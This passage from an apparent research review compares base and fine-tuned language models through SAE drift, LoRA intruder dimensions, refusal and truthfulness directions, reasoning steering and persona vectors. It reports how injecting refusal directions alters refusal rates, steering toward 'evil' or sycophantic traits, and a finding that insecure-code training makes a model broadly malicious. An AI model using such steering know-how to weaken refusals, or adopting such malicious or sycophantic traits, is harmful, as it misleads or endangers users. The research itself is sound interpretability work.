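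*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the transfer test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and separated the effect of the text from that of the model. Moving from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised the variance that the base SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from unfamiliar text. The increase was very small for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in their pretraining data.

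This applies only partly to Chopra's result. Chopra ran both versions of the model on the same text, so a change of text cannot explain the drop in latent similarity. But changing the model itself made the dictionary only slightly less accurate, at least in those six models. If that also holds for Chopra's four, most of the latent change happened inside the space the old dictionary covers, which would be evidence that fine-tuning amplified or repurposed existing features rather than building new ones.

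Galichin and colleagues draw that conclusion for chat training in general, and argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts. They ran web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations was below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction approximated the chat activation with 0.3 to 0.7 times the error of using the base activation. The number of latents active in both models was only 0.1 to 0.5 times the number active in at least one.

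Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. A cosine below 0.9 between vectors of equal length means a squared distance above 0.2 times the squared length. An SAE that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained would have a smaller error than that on most of these tokens, unless it reconstructed them worse than usual. The overlap can also be low when the activation has barely changed, as in the seven-latent example above, where it is $1/7 = 0.14$. Base SAEs also remained about 9% worse on chat activations than SAEs trained on the chat models, and some of that gap could be new content. A feature that makes up a quarter of an activation's variance on one token in a thousand adds 0.025% to the total, so a new feature that mattered for rare requests would barely change these averages.

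### How many parameters fine-tuning needs

Distances between weights are another way to estimate the size of the change. An older version of the question asks how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a model's original weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $\theta_d$, which a fixed random projection $P$ spread over all $D$ weights:

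$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning, and called it the task's intrinsic dimension. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, it was 207 for recognising paraphrases and 774 for a larger task, recognising duplicate questions.

The 90% rule lowers the numbers. If full training reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%, and guessing on a yes-or-no task already earns about 50%, so the short vector has to deliver only about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. The numbers are still tiny, and Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that pretraining is responsible. They retrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at successive checkpoints, and found that it fell steadily as pretraining went on.

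*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimensionality in current models by varying the size of a low-rank update, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with seven algorithms meaningfully changed only a small fraction of the weights, even though all of them could change.

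These findings are good evidence that fine-tuning relies on what pretraining built. They don't rule out new features, because the number of adjustable parameters is a poor measure of whether a feature is new. In the three-direction toy model, fine-tuning introduced refusal along the unused direction $w$. If the relevant weight patterns were fixed in advance, it could do this by adjusting only two numbers, how strongly the earlier layers write along $w$ and how strongly the later layers read it.

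### Intruder dimensions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) builds the small update into the training method. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$, and $\alpha$ scales the update. To study the update's effect, researchers decompose the matrix into singular vectors, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The matrix maps an input along $v_i$ to an output along $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$, so the pairs with the largest singular values have the most influence on the output.

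*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compared the leading singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training in RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B. It defines an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the top ten singular vectors at ranks up to 256. They disappeared at rank 2,048 when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics. Full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, almost never produced them, even with loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

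An intruder is a strong output direction that resembles none of the old ones, but it is not necessarily a new feature. Adding a large enough multiple of a random vector to the matrix also creates an intruder, even though a random vector carries no information about any task. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates how large the addition has to be in each layer from the singular values of the original matrix. If the update's direction is unrelated to the old singular vectors, an intruder appears once the update's largest singular value passes a critical strength $\bar\theta$. Across 9,840 layer scans, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82% of cases, although trained updates tended to cross somewhat earlier than predicted.

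The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning produces no intruders. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, so its strongest component was 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. At similar task performance, LoRA concentrates comparable energy in at most $r$ directions. The absence of intruders is therefore weak evidence about whether full fine-tuning built a feature, because a new feature spread thinly across many matrices would produce none.

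The number of intruders also depends on the model and the training settings. With rank-256 LoRA, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's layers, 8–17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate on Mistral, the share of layers with intruders fell from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* tested what intruders do by scaling the top one in each matrix down to 30% of its strength. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, this lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the damage fine-tuning did to the model's predictions on pretraining text. At rank 16 it lowered test accuracy by 15%, so some intruders carry part of the skill. In many cases, though, the new direction mostly interfered with old abilities.

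A direction that is new to one matrix may not be new to the model. An intruder in one layer's output matrix may point along a direction that other layers of the base model already use, or it may be a blend of many old outputs. The old singular vectors can also be unstable when their singular values are close. If two singular values are 2.01 and 2, a 5% change to the matrix can rotate their vectors by more than 40 degrees within the plane they share, which lowers the cosines to about 0.7 even though the plane stays the same. *VeFA* (2025) points out that merely reordering singular vectors also lowers the cosines between those in corresponding positions, so it compares the subspaces the vectors span instead. Reordering doesn't affect the intruder count, which checks each vector against all the old ones.

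### What a distance can bound

Activation distance does set a strict limit. For any feature direction $\phi$ of length 1, the reading along it can't change by more than the activation moved:

$$|\phi^\top h' - \phi^\top h| \le \|h' - h\|$$

If an activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.96 with its fine-tuned counterpart of the same length, no feature's strength has changed by more than about 28. That rules out very strong new features on that token, but a new feature of strength 20 could still have appeared. The limit applies to each token separately, so the average cosine can be high even if some tokens' activations changed much more. If 17% of tokens had a cosine of 0.85 and the rest 0.98, the average would still be about 0.96.

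Within that limit, the distance moved does not show which changes affect behaviour. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, trained four models with LoRA to be helpful, harmless or both, and tracked their activations on 750 prompts. Their method links activations within a set distance of each other, then increases that distance and records when clusters merge and loops open or close. Most of the reorganisation came early in training, when the three objectives were still nearly indistinguishable. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the activations' centre and their overall spread, soon returned to baseline while the loops kept changing. Yet the three base models refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout training. Refusal rates changed much only in Phi-3, which was already instruction-tuned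 and ended at 8–40% depending on the objective.

Xie and Alanwar applied the rank-256 Mistral update at twice its trained strength, either only to layers past the intruder threshold or only to layers below it, keeping the total norm the same. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the layers past the threshold and to 39 when they changed the layers below it.

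## Directions tested across models: refusal, truthfulness and backtracking

Distances between activations or weights combine all the effects of fine-tuning. To study a single behaviour, such as refusal, researchers extract a direction from either the base model or the fine-tuned one and test it in the other.

### Moving a direction between models

The usual method of extraction is the difference of means, which researchers also use to make steering vectors. For two sets of prompts, $D_+$ and $D_-$, that differ in one respect, the direction at layer $\ell$ and a chosen token is

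$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h_\ell(x)$$

For refusal, $D_+$ contains harmful requests and $D_-$ contains harmless ones. Using true and false statements instead gives a truthfulness direction. The same subtraction also produces persona vectors, which track character traits.

Since a fine-tuned model usually keeps the base model's coordinates, a researcher can use $r$ in the other model in two ways. Measuring how strongly that model's activations point along $r$ on each kind of prompt (probing) tests what triggers the direction. Injecting $r$ into the activations and observing the output (steering) tests the direction's effects. The best direction for probing need not be the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for the same concepts and found that the best ones for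 steering were closer to the plain difference of means than the best ones for probing. So if $r$ separates prompts well but steers badly, that may not be evidence about fine-tuning.

Forward transfer applies a direction found in the base model to the fine-tuned model. If it works, the fine-tuned model's later layers respond to something the base model already represented. Backward transfer applies a direction found in the fine-tuned model to the base model. If it works, the base model's later layers could already produce the behaviour when given that direction.

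The three-direction toy model shows how the results can differ. There, $u$ tracks dangerous subject matter, $v$ tracks whether the speaker is declining, $w$ is unused before fine-tuning, and a model refuses when its score exceeds 1. The base model's refusal vector (its activation on the nerve agent request minus its activation on the cake recipe) is $2u + 0.5v$. Suppose a researcher adds each model's refusal vector, at its natural size, to the other model's activation on the cake recipe. The scores are:

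| What fine-tuning changed | Forward: base vector in the fine-tuned model | Backward: fine-tuned vector in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of $v$ | 0.5, no refusal | 1.5, refusal |
| Triggers of $v$ | 0.5, no refusal | 1.5, refusal |
| Effects of $u$ | 1.5, refusal | 0.5, no refusal |
| New direction $w$ | 0.5, no refusal | 0.5, no refusal |

If fine-tuning made an old feature stronger or gave it new triggers, only backward transfer works, because the base vector contains too little of $v$. If fine-tuning gave an old direction new effects, only forward transfer works. This pattern depends on the size of the vectors. Tripling them brings every score in the table to at least 1.5, and all eight tests produce refusals.

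### Refusal in base models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extracted refusal directions from 13 chat models. In an appendix, they tested whether the direction exists before safety training. For four models, they ran a total of 128 harmful and harmless instructions through both the chat model and its base model, then computed the cosine between each last-token activation and the chat model's refusal direction. The base and chat models behaved similarly, with high cosines on harmful instructions and low ones on harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

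The test measured the direction without injecting it, so it can't distinguish a refusal feature from a feature for dangerous content. The dangerous-content feature dominates the refusal vectors in the toy model too.

Arditi and colleagues also assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), using Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They put 100 harmful instructions into a chat-style format and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. About half of the refusal behaviour was therefore present before chat training, and the base models already refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

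Kissane and colleagues then computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of instructions in both the base and chat versions, and added each direction to the base model's activations. With either direction, the Qwen and Gemma base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. The researchers adjusted how strongly they added the directions, which weakens the inference somewhat, as the tripled toy vectors show. They also report that when nothing was added, the refusals these two base models produced depended on the same direction. This is better evidence that chat training reinforced a mechanism the models already used, because adding a direction cannot show that a model uses it on its own.

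Qwen and Gemma are awkward test cases because they came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may include ChatGPT refusals that had spread across the web. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, described adding synthetic text and instruction data to pretraining, and that Google filtered Gemma 2's data for unsafe content. If pretraining included assistant transcripts, a refusal feature in the "base" model is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

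LLaMA 1 is a cleaner case because its web data predates November 2022. It refused about half of the harmful requests too, but its replies were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, wrote long moral explanations. The base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. Directions transferred less well between the two models, and the base model's refusals did not seem to depend on a single direction. Kissane and colleagues think this suggests that chat training changed LLaMA 1 more than the newer models, though they note that LLaMA 1 was also less capable.

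A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant but doesn't mention refusing, it refused all of them, often incompetently. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt format, and Kissane and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact percentages. Arthur Conmy, a coauthor of the post, suggested that the incompetent refusals reflect how often people online write that they can't help because they don't know how.

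### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with SFT models and instruct models, meaning those that have gone through every stage of post-training. Most of its results come from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It examines four aspects of behaviour, and the results for refusal differ from those for the other three.

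To locate factual knowledge, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris. If a replacement moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", they marked that layer and token as a place where the knowledge mattered. The maps of these places for the base and instruct versions of Llama had correlations of 0.980 to 0.998 on seven datasets. One of those datasets came from the SFT model's own training data, so the match can't be explained by fine-tuning never having touched the topic.

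These correlations are less impressive than they look. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides small changes. Also, the two statements in most pairs differ only in their subject. Any model that can do the task must therefore carry information from the subject to the last token, which left little room for the maps to differ.

Du and colleagues copied hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states copied the other way often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old knowledge representations and adds new ones. But a whole hidden state also carries everything else post-training changed, so the failures in the base model may be unrelated to how the model stores facts.

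The truthfulness direction kept its meaning, approximate size and effect through fine-tuning. It is the difference between a model's mean activations on true and false statements. As a classifier on the instruct model's activations, the base model's direction scored within 4 percentage points of the instruct model's own direction on all six test sets, and did better on three. Adding either direction to the instruct model's activations also shifted it towards the opposite answer. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the instruct model's direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 and the base model's 0.66 to 0.90, with a difference of at most 0.04 on any test set.

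Refusal transferred much less well. Du and colleagues added refusal directions to Llama's activations at their natural size and counted how many of 100 harmless requests each version refused:

| Direction added | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| The model's own | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| The base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| The SFT model's | not reported | 100% | 98% |

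The base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited, and they report the same for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Their claim of limited transfer is too strong for the SFT model in this test, because the base direction made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. A companion test on harmful requests supports the claim better, because the base direction had almost no effect on either post-trained model.

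The last comparison was about confidence, the probability a model gives to the token it produces. Confidence differs between base and post-trained models, and "entropy neurons" in the final MLP block may explain why. These neurons have large output weights but barely affect which token ranks first, so they act like a temperature setting on the whole distribution. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model and found that base and post-trained models largely shared them, with very similar weights. They concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only output weights, so they would miss an existing neuron that fires more often or more strongly after post-training, which would be amplification.

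### How both refusal results can hold

Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, appear in both studies, so the disagreement can't come from the choice of model. Kissane and colleagues moved the chat direction backward into the base model, while Du and colleagues moved the base direction forward into the instruct model. In the toy table, transfer that works backward but not forward is the pattern for an old feature that became stronger or acquired new triggers. On that reading, the base model's difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts mostly captures subject matter and only a little refusal. The chat model refuses nearly every harmful request, so its difference contains far more of the refusal feature.

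Arditi and colleagues' measurements are also compatible with Du and colleagues' low cosines. Suppose the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 units overall and by 3 units along the chat direction. If activations vary little along that direction, it separates the two kinds of prompt cleanly, even though its cosine with the base direction is only 0.3. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token for each model, and if those choices differed between models, that would also lower the cosines.

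In Du and colleagues' table, the base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests but barely affected the instruct model, so differences in strength do not explain all of the results. The base model's direction may represent a different kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct directions that each induce refusals in a different style, so two directions can both cause refusals without pointing the same way.

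*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of matched prompts and six instruction-tuned models. The two refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy (chance is 50%). If a base model's refusals are mostly of the "I don't know how" kind, as LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals suggest, and a chat model's mostly concern safety, this asymmetry would make backward transfer (chat to base) easier than forward transfer (base to chat). Son and colleagues did not test base models, so this is only a conjecture.

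The SFT model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the public dataset Tulu 3, and Meta trained the instruct model separately from the same base. Yet the SFT model's refusal direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Two independent training runs seem unlikely to produce interchangeable directions unless something in the base model, or in the refusals both datasets contain, led to them. The difference between 85% and 8% for the base direction can't show which stage of post-training changed the refusal direction, because the SFT model is not an earlier checkpoint of the instruct model.

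A base-model direction can also fail in the fine-tuned model without fine-tuning having built a new mechanism. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a model fine-tuned to detect when someone was steering it. In both the base and fine-tuned models, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) predicted how an injected vector would change later activations. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.79 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one. The two maps predicted changes in different directions, and injecting the change predicted by the base model's map into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection. The paper concludes that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway towards a new readout.

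### Backtracking

Backtracking shows the reverse pattern. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach, which base models rarely do. Ward and colleagues looked for the source of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on text generated by DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, R1.

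They ran the reasoning model on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where the model backtracked. They then ran both the reasoning model and the base model over the same text. To get each model's backtracking vector, they took its average activation at layer 10 shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracted its average over the whole dataset. The most effective window was 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, around the start of the preceding sentence. The base model's vector therefore comes from processing the reasoning model's text, rather than from generating backtracking itself.

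The vectors derived from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both increased backtracking in the reasoning model by a similar amount. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength Ward and colleagues tried. Forward transfer worked and backward transfer failed, which in the toy table is the pattern for an old direction with new effects. They interpret the result the same way.

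They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". When they read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real examples. The measure agreed less well with GPT-4o's labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64% without steering and 54% at the strongest steering. The drop comes from precision, which fell from 63% to 48%, so strong steering produces more "wait"s that GPT-4o doesn't count as backtracking. The measure would also miss any case where a base model reconsiders its approach without using either word.

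Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions on the reasoning model: adding the overall mean activation, adding random noise, amplifying the existing activations, and adding vectors for two other reasoning behaviours, deduction and setting up the problem. The behaviours came from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which identified them by comparing 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of the five, but random noise also made the model use "wait" noticeably more often, and the output stayed coherent. The reasoning model may generally tend to stop and reconsider when something disturbs its activations, in which case almost any disturbance would trigger backtracking more easily in it than in the base model.

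The vector doesn't work simply by making the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues projected the layer-10 base vector onto the output weights for "wait" and "but" and found no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers scored highly on those words but were less effective for steering.

The direction is also active across much of the model's ordinary text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. It induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and they present the result as an existence proof from a single model. There is good evidence that fine-tuning connected something the base model represents to a new behaviour, but most of the backtracking mechanism remains unexplained.

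Tool use is a similar case. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that a base model with 270 million parameters had more features specific to particular tools than its instruction-tuned version, but steering the base model was ineffective. In instruction-tuned models, the steering directions at the final layer aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely with the output direction for the tool's name than in base models. Instruction tuning seems to have linked information the base model already had to the output.

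### Steering base models towards reasoning

Backtracking is only one part of reasoning, and inducing it would not necessarily make a base model solve more problems. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's accuracy they could recover by steering its base model. Their method has several steps:

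1. They train a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each latent stands for a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. They run the base model over text from the reasoning model and find the tokens where the two models would have chosen differently.
3. For each category, they train a steering vector in the base model to make the reasoning model's choice more likely at those tokens. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
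4. To solve a new problem, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE picks the category and the base model receives that category's vector.

Venhoff and colleagues optimise the vectors inside the base model, with the reasoning model's text as the target, so the vectors are not taken from the reasoning model. The small dictionary avoids some of the instability of large SAEs. Between training runs with different seeds, 93% of its latents matched, compared with about 30% for Paulo and Belrose's large SAEs on Llama.

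They tried this on nine pairs of models. Four reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, which applies reinforcement learning directly to Qwen base models. Four were DeepSeek distillations, which developers fine-tuned by SFT on reasoning text from R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning. Five of the pairs show the range on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

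| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
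| Qwen2.5 32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement learning pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for SFT, but their four distilled pairs average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only when QwQ is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while SFT on another model's reasoning adds new ones.

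The 76% average makes steering look more effective than it is, because some of the gaps are small. On one benchmark, the smallest ORZ model scored only 9.7 points above its base, and steering closed 107% of that gap. The three pairs that start from Qwen2.5 32B allow a fairer comparison, since their reasoning models score within three points of one another. Steering added about 21 points on MATH500 in the pair with the reinforcement learning model and about 5 in each of the other two.

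Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might reflect the limits of their method. The disagreement rates support this explanation, since they steered about 5–12% of tokens for the ORZ pairs but 12–24% for the distilled ones. A few vectors therefore had to account for many more differences, some perhaps only stylistic. However, the failure on Llama 3.1 8B fits Ward and colleagues' result for the same pair, in which no vector made the base model backtrack.

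Four controls on two of the ORZ pairs show that the method needs both the trained vectors and the timing, which comes from the reasoning model. The full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random at each step reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions lowered accuracy below the unsteered base model's, and keeping only the learned strengths, with random directions and categories, also failed to help. Steering at random positions lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy and closed 28% of the gap for the 32B model.

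### Whether the model normally uses the direction

An injected direction can cause a behaviour even if the model never produces that direction itself. This objection applies most strongly to Venhoff and colleagues' result because they trained their vectors. Training searches for any vector that makes certain tokens more likely, so it can find an unused direction that happens to affect the later layers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that trained vectors steered Gemma 2 2B much better than directions extracted from the model's own activations. On 500 concepts, the extracted directions reached at most 0.207 on a steering score from 0 to 2, while trained vectors reached 0.867 and a LoRA fine-tune reached 0.914. Doubling the strength of the best extracted direction lowered its score to 0.017 because the text became incoherent.

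Trained steering vectors are closer to a very small fine-tuning run than to a measurement of the base model. Comparing them with random directions doesn't rule out that training installed the behaviour, because random directions aren't trained. The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT is more robust, because Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors in the same way for both. If this training could install any behaviour in any base model, it should have succeeded with the distilled (SFT) models too. This suggests that reinforcement learning moved models less far from what their base models could do than SFT did, but it doesn't show that the base models already had a feature for each reasoning step.

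Extracted directions are less exposed to this problem, but a difference of means can contain several features. In the toy example, the strengthened model's refusal vector is $2u + 1.5v$. The base model's activations on dangerous prompts point along this vector because of $u$, and injecting it causes refusals because of $v$. Both tests succeed, even though the base model does not connect dangerous requests to refusing. Arditi and colleagues' measurement and Kissane and colleagues' injection could likewise succeed for different reasons. However, the Qwen and Gemma base models refused selectively without steering, and those refusals depended on the direction, which counts against this explanation for them.

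A stronger test is to inject a state that the base model can reach without fine-tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) does this for "caving", in which a model follows a biasing cue in the prompt. The researchers took the average activation of an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts without cues, subtracted the base model's average on the same kind of prompts, and added the difference to the base model at one of two early layers. Caving rose from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, while a random vector of about the same length left it at 0.17 or 0.18. They also computed a second vector from the base model alone, by putting eight turns of generic dialogue before each prompt and subtracting the activations without them. That vector raised caving to 0.53 at one layer and 0.62 at the other, between a half and two thirds of the increase from the SFT vector. They extracted both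 vectors from half of the test items and evaluated them on the rest. For caving, a good part of the shift that SFT produced also occurs in the base model when its prompt looks like a conversation.

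## Persona directions followed through pretraining and post-training

A base model may respond to a conversational prompt much as an SFT model does because it has already learned what kind of speaker appears in conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base a general account of AI assistants on this idea, which they don't claim is original. They write that in pretraining, language models "learn to be predictive models that are capable of simulating diverse personas", since continuing a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then "refines the LLM's model of a certain persona which we call the Assistant." On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is mostly interacting with that character.

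The forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*, adds a more formal statement. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over the characters the Assistant might be, and every post-training example is evidence about which one it is. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a character $k$, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, k)\,P(k)$$

Suppose the base model puts 60% weight on a patient expert, 30% on a curt one and 10% on a malicious one. A training example contains a friendly correction of a user's mistake, which these characters would write with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Training on this example would move the weights to about 90%, 9% and 0.6%. A character with no initial weight could never gain any. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a base model already represents the traits that distinguish characters, and that post-training mostly changes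 how active they are, which would be amplification.

Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates such a distribution. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model usually picks and one it usually avoids. It predicted the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time, while across many variants the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Learning about the Assistant's character should not change what the model predicts about a coin in the user's turn.

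The hypothesis also leaves room for new capabilities, which makes it hard to refute. No character in pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so when a model learns it, Marks and colleagues treat this as the model learning that the Assistant knows it. In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that most of the evidence could also have supported the hypothesis if it had come out the other way. The reader's example was that training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. If the model had stayed benign, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely unskilled. An author replied that the insecure code looked deliberate, and that a model trained on archaic bird names answered as if it were the 19th century. The reader conceded that the objection applied less well to the bird example, but still wanted predictions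 made in advance. The claim that base models already represent character traits is easier to test.

### Extracting a trait from a base model

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait. For an instruction-tuned model, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) calls for either the trait or its opposite. The vector is the difference of means between the two sets of responses.

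Developers do not train base models to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used fiction instead. Each prompt describes a character called Alex, for example as someone who delights in causing suffering or as a kind and ethical person. It then sets up a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the model continues the text.

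Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout pretraining. They chose 17, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens and concentrated in the early part of the run. They tested four traits:

- **Evil:** seeking to harm or manipulate people.
- **Sycophantic:** telling people what they want to hear.
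- **Impolite:** being rude or dismissive.
- **Humorous:** preferring jokes and a playful tone.

For each trait they combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions of Alex. GPT-4.1-mini judged every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discarded those that failed to pass 50 on both. They computed the persona vector $v$ from the remaining text, at layer 16 or 20. To steer, they added it to the activations with this formula:

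$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of an activation in the model that receives the vector, so $c$ is a fraction of that length. Activation lengths vary widely over pretraining, so without this scaling a push that is gentle at one checkpoint might be overwhelming at another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set $c$ to 0.3 for humour and 0.5 for the other traits. A push of 0.5 is large, turning the activation by 27 degrees if $v$ is perpendicular to it. They measured the effect as the rise in the judge's trait score on 20 new situations with no description of Alex's character.

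### When the vectors appear

Working persona vectors appeared by 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens, or roughly as much text as 100,000 books. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was too incoherent, or did not express the trait well enough, to compute a vector. The underlying directions could therefore have formed earlier, before the model was fluent enough for the method to detect them.

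The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common and simple each trait is in web text.

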